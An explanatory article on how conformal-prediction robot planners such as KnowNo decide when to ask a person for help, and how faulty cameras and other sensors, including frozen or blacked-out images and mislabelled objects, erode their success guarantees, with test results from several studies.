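# How confidence-based robot planners cope with faulty cameras and other sensors

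## How a robot planner uses confidence, and what it takes from its sensors

A robot planner is the part of a robot's software that chooses the next step towards a goal, such as picking up a cup, opening a drawer or waiting. A separate piece of software, the perception module, turns raw readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene, often just a list of objects. The planner works only from this description.

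Many recent planners are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can take an instruction in everyday words and interpret it with a lot of common sense about kitchens and cupboards. But it can also produce a wrong plan as fluently as a right one, and a robot that carries out a wrong plan can break things.

A confidence-based planner gives each step the robot might take a confidence score, and when no single step stands out, the robot stops and asks a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented the best-known example, KnowNo (from "Know When You Don't Know"), in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). KnowNo comes with a statistical guarantee that, under certain assumptions, the robot will reach a success rate the user chooses.

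### One instruction, from camera to action

Suppose someone in an office kitchen says "Place the bowl in the microwave, please." Two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction doesn't specify which one to use, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

The perception module outputs a sentence listing a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The software adds some fixed facts about the kitchen (it has a microwave and landfill, recycling and compost bins), the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The LLM plans from this text alone, without the picture, so KnowNo's guarantee depends on the text describing the scene correctly.

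The LLM then writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order because LLMs tend to favour certain letters, and labels the options A to E. In a second query, it asks the LLM for the letter of the correct option. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the software can read off the probability of each of the five letters and use it as the confidence in that option.

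Using a single letter avoids penalizing long answers. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it falls as the sentence gets longer. When Ren and colleagues tried whole-sentence probabilities on instructions with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help every time. With letters, it needed no help in about a fifth of the trials.

For the bowls, the confidences come out like this:

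- 0.44: put the plastic bowl in the microwave
- 0.41: put the metal bowl in the microwave
- 0.08: put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin
- 0.03: put the metal bowl in the landfill bin

The robot acts if exactly one option clears the cut-off, and otherwise it asks. Here the cut-off is 0.21 and two options clear it, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person says plastic, and a low-level controller (the software that turns a chosen step into motion) moves the arm. A planner that always took the top option would also have chosen correctly here, since plastic scored 0.03 higher than metal.

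### Where the cut-off comes from

An LLM's raw confidences are poor guides on their own, since answers it gives a confidence of 0.44 aren't necessarily right 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore gets its cut-off of 0.21 from conformal prediction, a method that uses past labelled cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the labelled cases separate from the model's training data.

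The calibration set consists of *n* past cases for which somebody has marked the right option. Each case's score is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. One of KnowNo's illustrations has an apple and a dirty sponge, with the instruction "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The model gave 0.56 to the correct option, putting the apple in the compost bin, so the case scores 0.44.

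Now sort the scores from smallest to largest, choose a tolerable error rate ε, and take the score at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score *q*. In a new case, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. The options that remain are the prediction set.

With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error of 15%, *k* is 100 × 0.85 = 85, so the cut-off is the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. Both bowls meet that threshold, so the robot asks. If the user tolerates only 5% error, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.15 and asks more often. Below 1% error, the formula requires a 100th score, but there are only 99, so the only safe choice is to keep all five options every time.

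The user sets ε, the error tolerance. Princeton University's *How do you make a robot smarter?* gives the example of a surgical robot, which would get a much lower tolerance than a robot that tidies a living room.

The 85th score is the cutoff because it gives the prediction set at least an 85% chance of containing the right option, provided the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones. When all 100 scores are ranked together, the new case's score, still unknown, is then equally likely to have any rank. In 85 of the 100 ranks it is no larger than the 85th old score, so the right option is in the prediction set. The probability is exactly 85% if no two scores tie.

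That argument does not require the confidences to be good. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the result holds even when the underlying model fits the data extremely badly. Poor confidences instead make the sets larger. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random selections of options, large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate but otherwise useless. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that keeping every option also meets the target. A robot that did this would ask about everything, so a test of such a planner has to count the questions as well as the successes.

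### What the guarantee promises

Coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the right answer. The 85% is average coverage over scenarios, so a planner can reach it and still fail systematically on some kinds of request. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of cases and the other 10%. A method that always covers the first group and never the second has 90% coverage overall. Similarly, a kitchen robot's planner could handle every request about drinks, fail every request about bowls, and still meet a 90% target if only one request in ten is about bowls. A guarantee for each individual case would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results that rule this out unless one makes assumptions about the data.

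The 85% is also an average over calibration sets, and a robot's owner has only one set, so the robot's true coverage may be above or below 85%. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, true coverage with 99 cases and an 85% target varies around 85% with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the setting so that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least the target. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

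The phrase "of the same kind" stands for the main assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. A series of cases is exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though each card changes the odds for the next, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. A rough test is to shuffle the new case in with the old ones and see whether an observer can pick it out more often than chance. If so, the assumption fails. It would fail for a robot with calibration cases from an office kitchen and a new job in a garage, because an observer could easily pick out the garage. Ren and colleagues state their guarantee for independent draws from one distribution, and they envisage a robot that collects its calibration cases in the home where it will work, with the resident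 supplying the true intentions.

Coverage is a property of prediction sets, but it also limits how often the robot fails to finish a task, which is what the owner cares about. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If the set contains the right option and others, the robot asks and the person picks the right one. The robot therefore fails only when the set lacks the right option, and conformal prediction caps how often that happens. This assumes that the person answers truthfully and that the arm does what the plan calls for.

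A robot can meet the target and still fail to ask when it should. In one kitchen scenario, with a Sprite and a Coke on the counter and a top and a middle drawer, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, and acted without asking. That happened to be what the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias in the LLM towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have got it wrong without asking. The guarantee allows such cases as long as they stay within the tolerated error.

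### Plans with several steps

Most errands take more than one step, and what the robot does at one step changes what it finds at the next. Errors at different steps are therefore not independent. If they were, 85% coverage at each of three steps would give about 61% coverage for the whole errand. The dependence also breaks the assumption behind the single-step method.

KnowNo avoids this problem by treating a whole sequence as one case. For each calibration sequence, the software finds the lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If the right options had confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, the lowest is 0.35 and the sequence's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The rest proceeds as before and yields one cut-off, which the robot applies at each step. The robot does not need to know the later steps, because the lowest confidence in a sequence clears a cut-off exactly when all of them do.

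In the calibration sequences, each step follows only correct steps. After a wrong step, the robot would be in a situation unlike those in the calibration set, but the run already counts as a failure by then, so the bound still holds.

Sometimes several options are acceptable, such as a Coke and a Sprite when a person wants any soda. The method then treats the acceptable option with the highest confidence as the correct one.

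### How KnowNo did in tests

Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, mostly with PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google language model. They mainly compared it with a method they call Simple Set, which treats the same confidences as accurate and adds options to its set, from most to least likely, until their total confidence passes the target. They also compared it with No Help, which always carries out the most likely option.

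The simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Each instruction was vague about an attribute ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl", when the person has a particular side in mind). Each method ran 200 trials in each setting, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions got vaguer. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of the attribute trials, 69% of the spatial ones and 79% of the numeric ones. At some success levels it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

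Two other methods show why the calibration step is useful. Asking the LLM directly which options might be correct gave only 35% task success on the spatial instructions. Polling the LLM with 20 different prompts and counting votes worked quite well but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios all 20 votes missed the right option, so its confidence was zero and no cut-off could recover it.

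In the first hardware test, a UR5 (a common industrial robot arm) sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the LLM knew. Each method had 50 runs, each with three items drawn from a set of 28. In the second test, a wheeled robot with an arm worked at an office kitchen counter with drawers and bins, and received a mix of clear, ambiguous and potentially unsafe requests, including the microwave request. Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set in simulation until it made as many planning errors as KnowNo, so the comparison is mainly about how much each method asks for help.

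| Test | Method | Right plan | Task finished | Average options kept | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 arm, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

KnowNo asked questions at a smaller share of steps than Simple Set, by 14 percentage points in both tests. But the arm still asked at least one question in 92% of its runs, compared with 100% for Simple Set. If Simple Set's nominal target had been 75%, it would have asked at 87% of steps. With fifty runs, the standard error on a success rate near 75% is about six points, so the close match with the target on the UR5 is partly luck.

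The kitchen robot chose the right step 87% of the time and finished the task 76% of the time. The gap comes from the arm, whose low-level actions worked in about 86% of cases (0.87 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75). Planning therefore met the 85% target, but task completion fell short. The UR5, by contrast, failed only one pick in 50 runs. In a smaller trial with two arms, where every instruction was ambiguous, the robot succeeded in nine of ten runs and asked for help nine times.

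Ren and colleagues also tested the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, without moving a robot. The model was strongly biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B, which made its confidences very poor. The plan was still right 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked a question in 86% of cases instead of 67%. This matches the theory, in which poor confidences lead to more questions but don't lower the success rate.

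All of these tests drew their calibration and trial cases from the same script, which samples objects, goals and instructions at random, so exchangeability was guaranteed. The tests are therefore a sound check of the mathematics on real LLMs but a weak guide to how a robot would perform in changing conditions. Some of the perception was also easier than it would be in a home. On the UR5, the object detector had trouble telling apart dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues changed the scenarios to avoid having such items appear together. In the kitchen, the tests of some harder jobs, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, assumed that the objects' locations were known.

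### What comes in from the sensors, and what can spoil it

In KnowNo, the planner receives sensor information only as a few sentences of text. Other planners take in more, such as a map of obstacles or distances from a depth camera or laser scanner. Most robots also have proprioception, which is readings of their own joint and gripper positions. With these readings, the software can detect that a gripper has closed all the way and therefore probably missed the cup.

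Some robots have no separate planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions, often with proprioception as a further input. The kitchen robot used a similar network, RT-1, to produce most of its motions from raw observations once the LLM had chosen a step. A VLA does not produce a list of options from A to E to count, so any measure of confidence has to come from something else, such as how much several sampled motions disagree.

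All of these systems depend on their readings, and a sensor fault, in the broad sense, is any condition that makes a reading wrong, missing or out of date. Some faults ruin an image so badly that anyone looking at it would notice. Others leave a crisp, ordinary picture that happens to be false. The main kinds are:

- Noise: random errors in a reading, such as the grain in a picture taken in poor light.
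- Blur: loss of sharpness, from movement or bad focus.
- Dirt: dust, grease or water on the lens, which hides or smears the same patch of every image.
- Blocked view: something stands between the camera and the object that matters, often the robot's own arm.
- Blackout: the image goes black while the rest of the robot keeps running.
- Freeze: the video stream repeats its last image, so the scene looks normal and is out of date.
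- Miscalibration: the software's record of where the camera sits, or of how its lens bends light, no longer matches the hardware, and every position comes out shifted. (The word has nothing to do with the calibration set of conformal prediction.)
- Dropout: readings go missing, anything from a few frames to an entire sensor.
- Deliberate interference: someone tampers with the input, for example by shining a laser into the camera or by placing a printed pattern in the scene to fool the object detector.

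## How a wrong reading gets past the planner's guarantee

Ren and colleagues say the primary limitation of their work is that KnowNo's guarantee assumes objects are "fully grounded in the text input" to the LLM. That is, the text must list every object that matters and describe each one correctly.

Allen Ren, the lead author, told MIT Technology Review that KnowNo assumes a robot's vision is always reliable, which may not be true with faulty sensors (*These robots know when to ask for help*, 2023).

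### Two plastic bowls, one of them metal

The robot gets the microwave request again, with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. This time glare makes the metal bowl look white, and the object detector labels it plastic. The text now lists two plastic bowls. Either would do, so the LLM writes a single option for both, which might get a confidence of 0.93. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Only that option clears the cut-off, which is still 0.21, so the robot doesn't ask and reaches for whichever bowl comes first in the software's list. About half the time that is the metal one.

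The 0.93 is reasonable given the text, since anyone who read it would put a plastic bowl in the microwave. The confidence measures how well an option fits the text, so it can be high even when the text is false. The detector may have been close to undecided, with 55% for plastic and 45% for metal, but if the software passes on only the top label, the LLM never receives that uncertainty.

A missing object can cause a similar error. If a cereal box hides the plastic bowl, the text lists only the metal one. "The bowl" is no longer ambiguous, so the LLM's confidence in the wrong bowl may rise. The right action isn't among the four options that the LLM wrote, so the person can supply it only if the prediction set includes the fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the robot asks for help. But the text gives the LLM little reason to put any probability on that option, unless the LLM accounts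 for the danger of metal in a microwave.

Detecting objects that aren't really there usually does less harm. A reflection in the microwave door might add a glass bowl to the list, which tends to give the planner an extra option and make the robot ask an unnecessary question. If the robot reaches for the glass bowl, its gripper closes on air, which it can detect from its joint readings.

With a stale scene, the text was accurate a minute ago, but the video has frozen and someone has since swapped the two bowls. A freeze can also leave the robot stuck over several steps, because the picture still shows the bowl on the counter after the arm has moved it, and the planner may choose the same step again.

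If the camera works but the detector swaps the labels on the two bowls, the text still correctly lists "a metal bowl and a plastic bowl". The confidences are the usual 0.44 and 0.41, and the robot asks which bowl to pick up. The person truthfully says "plastic", and the arm picks up the metal bowl, even though neither the planner nor the person made a mistake. Grounding therefore requires each label to be attached to the right object, as well as a correct list of objects.

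### How much a wrong description can cost

To put a limit on the damage, compare each real run with an imagined one. The imagined run has the same kitchen, the same request, the same person and the same random draws in the software, but its description is always correct. KnowNo's guarantee holds there, so the imagined run fails with probability at most ε, the tolerated error. Whenever the real description is correct too, the two runs are identical and end the same way. So the real run can fail where the imagined one succeeds only if the real description was wrong. If *p* is the chance of a wrong description, then

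P(the real run fails) ≤ ε + *p*

If a planner tolerates a 15% error rate and receives a wrong description in 10% of runs, it fails in at most 25% of runs. Its guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to 75%.

The 75% floor holds whether or not the two kinds of error are independent, because it assumes the worst case, in which every wrong description causes a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. If wrong descriptions always caused failure but occurred independently of the planner's own errors, the success rate would be 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. Some wrong descriptions do no harm, such as a green apple listed as red when the request is about bowls, so *p* needs to count only the mistakes that change the outcome.

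A value of 10% for *p* is plausible. If a counter holds ten objects and the detector gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, the whole list is right only about 90% of the time. The owner also has to estimate *p*, and ten wrong descriptions in 100 test scenes are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%. At 18%, the floor is 67%. Those 100 scenes also reflect only the lighting and lens condition on the day of the test.

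Lowering ε can make up for some of the loss. An owner who wants 85% success despite a *p* of 10% can set ε to 5% and accept more questions. Once *p* reaches 15%, no setting of ε can guarantee 85% success.

Arm failures lower the minimum success rate in the same way. The kitchen robot's arm failed in about 14% of cases, and subtracting 15%, 10% and 14% from 100% leaves a minimum of 61%.

For errands with several steps, the robot describes the scene afresh each time, and every description is another chance to go wrong. The real run now matches the imagined one until the first wrong description. KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, so ε still counts once for the errand, while the chances of a wrong description add up over the steps. With a 15% tolerated error, the floors are:

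| Steps in the errand | 2% wrong descriptions per step | 10% wrong descriptions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 55% |
| 5 | 75% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | none |

Adding up the chance of a mistake at each step overstates the risk if mistakes tend to occur together. If mistakes are independent, three steps that each have a 10% chance of a wrong description will include at least one wrong description 27% of the time, which gives a floor of 58%. If the same mistake repeats at every step, the chance stays at 10% and the floor is 75%.

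Long-running mistakes are common in robots that store what they see. Infobae's *Un nuevo sistema del MIT permite que los robots detecten y corrijan* (2026) describes a robot memory built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a vision model writes a caption for each object and the software stores the caption in a 3D map. In one example, the system mistook a grey chimney on a roof for a squirrel, and that caption could stay in the map even after the robot had gathered better views. Within a single errand, a stored mistake does less harm than new mistakes at every step. But it remains for later errands, so a robot that has stored a defibrillator as a fire extinguisher will go wrong every time somebody needs the defibrillator.

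### Faults the calibration set contains, and faults it doesn't

The derivation so far assumes the calibration descriptions are correct, as they are when the object list comes straight from a script. If the owner instead collects the calibration cases through the same imperfect camera and detector that the robot will use, wrong descriptions appear in calibration about as often as in use. A new case is then still exchangeable with the old ones, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

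Including detector errors in the calibration data raises the cut-off, so the robot asks more questions. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and a 15% tolerated error, so the cut-off comes from the 85th smallest score. In ten of the cases, the detector called a metal bowl plastic. The person labelling them looks at the counter, sees that the listed option would put metal in the microwave, and marks "an option not listed here" as correct. The LLM gave that option 0.02, so each of these cases scores 0.98. These are the ten highest scores, so the cut-off comes from the 85th smallest of the 89 good scores, which is roughly their 95th percentile instead of their 85th.

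With the illustrative scores used earlier for a 15% and a 5% tolerated error, the threshold an option must meet falls from 0.30 to about 0.15. The robot therefore asks more often in every scene, including those the camera reads perfectly. This is in effect the same trade-off as lowering ε to 5% by hand.

If 20 of the 99 cases are bad, the 85th smallest score is a bad one, say 0.97. The robot then keeps every option with confidence of at least 0.03, which in the original bowl scene means all five.

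Calibrating through the faulty camera works only if the labeller judges each option by the real scene. Someone who works only from the text will mark "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" as correct, so the scores won't reflect the detector's mistakes. If the detector swaps the two bowls' labels, there is a problem even with a careful labeller. The option that would succeed is then "put the metal bowl in the microwave", because the arm would fetch the plastic one, but a person in the kitchen who hears the robot's question will still answer "plastic". A robot that pointed at the bowls instead of naming them would avoid this.

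Calibration makes no such allowance for a fault that first appears afterwards. Suppose that a new fault affects 5% of runs, regardless of the kind of request, and that in the worst case the prediction set never contains the right option in those runs. The other 95% still have 85% coverage, so overall coverage is at least 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. If the fault mainly affects requests that the planner handles well, coverage is at least 85 − 5 = 80%, which matches the earlier bound for *p* = 5%.

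A familiar fault can also become more frequent. If grease on the lens spoiled one scene in ten during calibration and spoils two in ten a year later, coverage falls by at most ten percentage points, because only the extra one in ten is new.

These are averages over runs, and camera faults aren't spread evenly over a fleet. In a fleet of twenty robots with equal workloads, one might have a camera that has failed in every run since the day after calibration, while the other nineteen are fine. For that robot *p* is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing and the robot may fail every time. The fleet as a whole still has coverage of at least 81%, because only one run in twenty is affected.

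The fleet's average success rate would barely reveal the broken robot. Over 100 logged runs, a rate near 81% has a standard error of about four points, as large as the drop from 85%. Separate records for each robot make the fault much easier to spot. A robot with an 85% success rate fails three times in a row only about once in 300 sets of three runs, so three straight failures are a strong reason to check the camera. Someone has to notice the failures, though, because the robot may have finished every run according to its own description of the scene.

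Recalibrating the broken robot separately would formally restore the guarantee, but it could leave the robot almost useless. If the robot's picture is black, the text lists no objects, and the right option is always "an option not listed here". After calibration on such cases, the robot would hand almost every request back to the person.

### When a person can put it right

In KnowNo, the person who helps the robot can only pick an option, supply the action if the right answer is "an option not listed here", or stop the robot. Ren and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't consider a person "providing information related to robot observation". The person's role is to say what they want, and the guarantee doesn't rely on them noticing anything about the scene.

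In a real kitchen, a person who hears "Which plastic bowl?" will probably say that one of them is metal. But the robot decides whether to ask based on the same faulty text. Mistakes that make a scene look simpler than it is are therefore the worst kind for this planner, because they remove both the right option and the question that would prompt someone to point it out. Mistakes that make the scene look more complicated mostly waste time.

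The helper's location also matters. Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026) describes delivery robots that can't open doors or push elevator buttons, and new AI that lets them ask people for help. Someone close enough to press the button can see the elevator directly, without relying on the robot's camera.

Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* makes a reasonable economic case for a "human-on-call" in small and medium-sized factories, a single remote operator who helps several robots when needed. But if the operator sees the workplace only through the robot's camera, a camera fault affects them both. If the picture goes black, the operator at least knows that something is wrong and can stop the robot. A frozen picture looks as normal to the operator as it does to the software, so the operator will answer the robot's question in good faith about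 a scene that no longer exists. The guarantee requires faithful help, and in this case one broken camera has made both the robot's description of the scene and the operator's help unreliable.

### Planners that came after KnowNo

Later planners with the same kind of guarantee are mostly designed to handle longer tasks and ask fewer questions. Two that build directly on KnowNo assume more about the scene than KnowNo does.

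*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced HERACLEs, a planner for missions in which some tasks must wait for others, such as delivering a pen to one place only after an apple or a drink has reached another. The user writes these conditions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about "eventually" and "until", and describes the sub-tasks in ordinary words. A conventional symbolic planner picks the next sub-task, and an LLM chooses the actions for it, using a prediction set at each step.

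HERACLEs is given the location and label of every object in its prompt (a bottle in the fridge at A, a pen at B), so it doesn't rely on a detector that could mislabel them. Its sensors only detect obstacles and report whether containers are open or closed, but errors in these readings could still do harm. In tests with correct descriptions, one of the LLM's typical mistakes was to send the robot to take an object out of a closed container. A sensor that reports a closed drawer as open would lead even a planner that reasons correctly to make the same mistake, and the guarantee doesn't account for such sensor errors.

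S-ATLAS extends the approach to teams of robots, which choose their actions in turn, each with the earlier choices in its prompt. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, assume that the free space and all object locations and labels are "a-priori known and static". In a footnote, they attribute all the uncertainty in task success to the LLM. The robots also complete the whole plan before any of them moves, so nothing they sense afterward can change it. A wrong entry in the description of the environment would reach every robot in the team.

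Wang and colleagues suggest carrying out each action as soon as the planner chooses it, then updating the prompt with new or missing objects from sensor feedback. They leave the formal version to future work. This would deal with a changing scene, but the guarantee would then depend on the feedback being correct.

In 110 simulated household scenarios with teams of up to 15 robots, S-ATLAS, using GPT-3.5 as the LLM, succeeded about 95% of the time when the target was 90% and about 97% when it was 95%. The simulated robots worked from known object locations, so these results measure how well the method handles the LLM's mistakes but not camera errors.

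Both planners also changed who helps. When HERACLEs is unsure, it first asks the symbolic planner for a different sub-task and turns to a person only if there is none. In S-ATLAS, the robots first try choosing in a different order. In one scenario, a water bottle was in a closed fridge, and one robot's set of options included both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When the order changed, another robot chose first and had only the fridge in its set, so the robots didn't need to ask a person. Trying again is a sensible way to settle doubts about the plan, but the second attempt uses the same description of the scene and would repeat any mistake in it. If the question does reach a person, both planners send the robot's own prompt along with the options, so a helper who can't see the room has only that text to go on.

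For a 90% target with Llama 2-13B, a small open LLM, Wang and colleagues report that HERACLEs asked for help at a rate of 9%, against 81% for KnowNo. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also aims to reduce questions, by using conformal prediction while fine-tuning the LLM so that the prediction sets shrink but the coverage guarantee stays. Users want fewer questions, and asking fewer is an improvement as long as the description is right. When the description is wrong, a planner that asks at 9% of steps gives a bystander far fewer chances to notice than one that asks at 81%. Help rates measured on correct descriptions don't show this drawback.

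Robot systems that offer no guarantee can also treat descriptions as correct. The MIT researchers behind the chimney example write that current robot memory systems treat their stored captions "as an oracle", according to OKDIARIO's *Confundía una chimenea con una ardilla*. Ren and colleagues used the same word in 2023, writing that KnowNo's observations could come from an object detector or "an oracle".

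Conformal methods have made more progress with sensing in path planning, where the robot has to find a way around obstacles. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) reports that, in tests with noisy and incomplete sensing, its planner succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for standard conformal prediction, and took shorter detours. Path planning is easier in one respect, because the robot can allow for an error in the distance to a wall by keeping a wider margin, which wouldn't help with a wrong label such as "plastic".

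## What camera and sensor faults do to robots in tests

Most of the policies in these tests are VLAs, and most of them give no confidence value. The tests therefore measure how much a fault worsens the robot's performance, not whether the robot could have warned anyone. The results still matter for planners like KnowNo, whose kitchen robot used a similar network for most of its motion. A bad camera could corrupt both that robot's description of the scene and its arm movements.

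Nearly all the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop jobs for a single robot arm, such as picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate. A policy usually gets two images, one from a fixed scene camera pointed at the table and one from a wrist camera that moves with the arm and points at the gripper. Without sensor faults, the best open policies finish 93% to 98% of the jobs.

### Blur, fog and a camera in the wrong place

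Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies, changing one thing at a time, including camera position, lighting, instruction wording and image quality. Moving the scene camera cut the success rate from 97% to 60% for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger policies, and from 94% to 16% for another, π0. Degrading the image with blur, fog or distortion like that of textured glass lowered it by 10 to 70 percentage points, depending on the policy.

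The wrist camera explains much of that spread. With degraded images, OpenVLA-OFT had a 77% success rate, while a version without the wrist camera had 51%. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) points out that LIBERO-Plus degrades only the scene camera's image. Real fog would affect both cameras, so these figures probably understate the harm.

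Newer policies do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, against 98.2% on the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus and 96.8% on the original tasks, for a policy with no extra training on the altered scenes. Fei and colleagues removed the variants that all or most of their test models solved, so both LIBERO-Plus scores come from deliberately hard cases.

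In a side experiment, Fei and colleagues simulated complete camera failure by replacing all the images with black ones, and success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three policies still completed 43%, 44% and 67% of their tasks using the wrist camera.

### Black images and frozen ones

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested outright camera failure much more thoroughly. They trained two current VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, each with and without proprioception. Then they blacked out or froze one camera at a time while the other kept working.

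These are the success rates (%) when the fault lasted from the start of the job. Each figure comes from 450 simulated episodes.

| Policy | Joint readings | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | yes | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 | no | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | yes | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | no | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

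Freezing the camera image reduced success more than blacking it out in every case where robots still sometimes succeeded under blackout. With a frozen wrist camera, almost every run failed, which is close to the worst case assumed in the earlier bound, where every faulty run fails.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it starts. In a separate set of 150 episodes per condition, the fault began shortly after the gripper had closed. With joint readings, π0.5 finished 77% of jobs with a black wrist camera and 69% with a frozen one, but only 7% with a frozen scene camera. This is probably because a robot already holding the bowl mostly needs to find the plate, and it uses the scene camera to do that.

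Suh and colleagues found further support for this by giving the policies one current image and one slightly old image, then checking which of the two the resulting commands matched. π0.5's commands followed the scene camera in 62% of cases while it was carrying an object, and in 23% to 42% at other stages of the job. GR00T's commands were split almost evenly between the two cameras while it was carrying an object and followed the wrist camera the rest of the time.

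### Equal failure, unequal damage

A robot that fails by hovering over the table is much less of a problem than one that fails by shoving a mug onto the floor. Suh and colleagues therefore recorded what the simulated arm did as well as whether it succeeded. Here are the results for π0.5 with joint readings and a fault from the start, as percentages of 150 episodes:

| Fault | Success | Moved another object over 2 cm | Sustained high force | Joint over its speed limit |
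|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

"Sustained high force" means more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for at least a quarter of a second. The software didn't log which surfaces were touching, so some of that force may come from the arm pressing against itself.

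The success rates in those rows differ, at 21% and 0%, so GR00T without joint readings gives a cleaner comparison. With the wrist camera faulty from the start, it failed all 150 episodes under both faults. Although the success rates were the same, a joint broke its speed limit in 18% of the blackout episodes and 90% of the frozen ones, and high force occurred in none of the blackout episodes and a third of the frozen ones.

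Dropped objects follow a different pattern. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the policies without joint readings dropped the object far more often under blackout than under freezing. In 150 episodes, π0.5 dropped it 43 times under blackout and GR00T 64 times, compared with 10 times each under freezing. A policy with neither a wrist view nor joint readings has almost no way to detect that the gripper is closed, and under blackout the commands switched between "open" and "close" more often than normal. With joint readings, π0.5 dropped the object six times under blackout and three times under freezing, and GR00T dropped it ten and six times, which are too few drops to separate the faults.

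*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated safety test with 66 scenarios, also found that even the strongest policy it tested sometimes finished the job unsafely. Changes to the scene or the image raised the risk much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did.

### Why a frozen picture is deceptive

A frozen camera image is accurate at the moment it freezes, so the policy's first commands are correct. The image becomes outdated once the arm moves.

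Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with its direction in a matching run without a fault. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite directions. With the wrist camera frozen, the policies with joint readings scored 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps (one second), so a monitor checking for odd movements would have detected nothing at first. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds in, π0.5 scored −0.10 and GR00T 0.07.

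With a black wrist camera, π0.5 still scored 0.74 in the later period. Its commands were about as large as with a frozen one, so the two faults differed in where the arm was heading, which fits the collision figures. With the scene camera, the arm ended up about equally far off course under both faults (0.33 frozen, 0.27 black), but the commands were larger when the camera was frozen.

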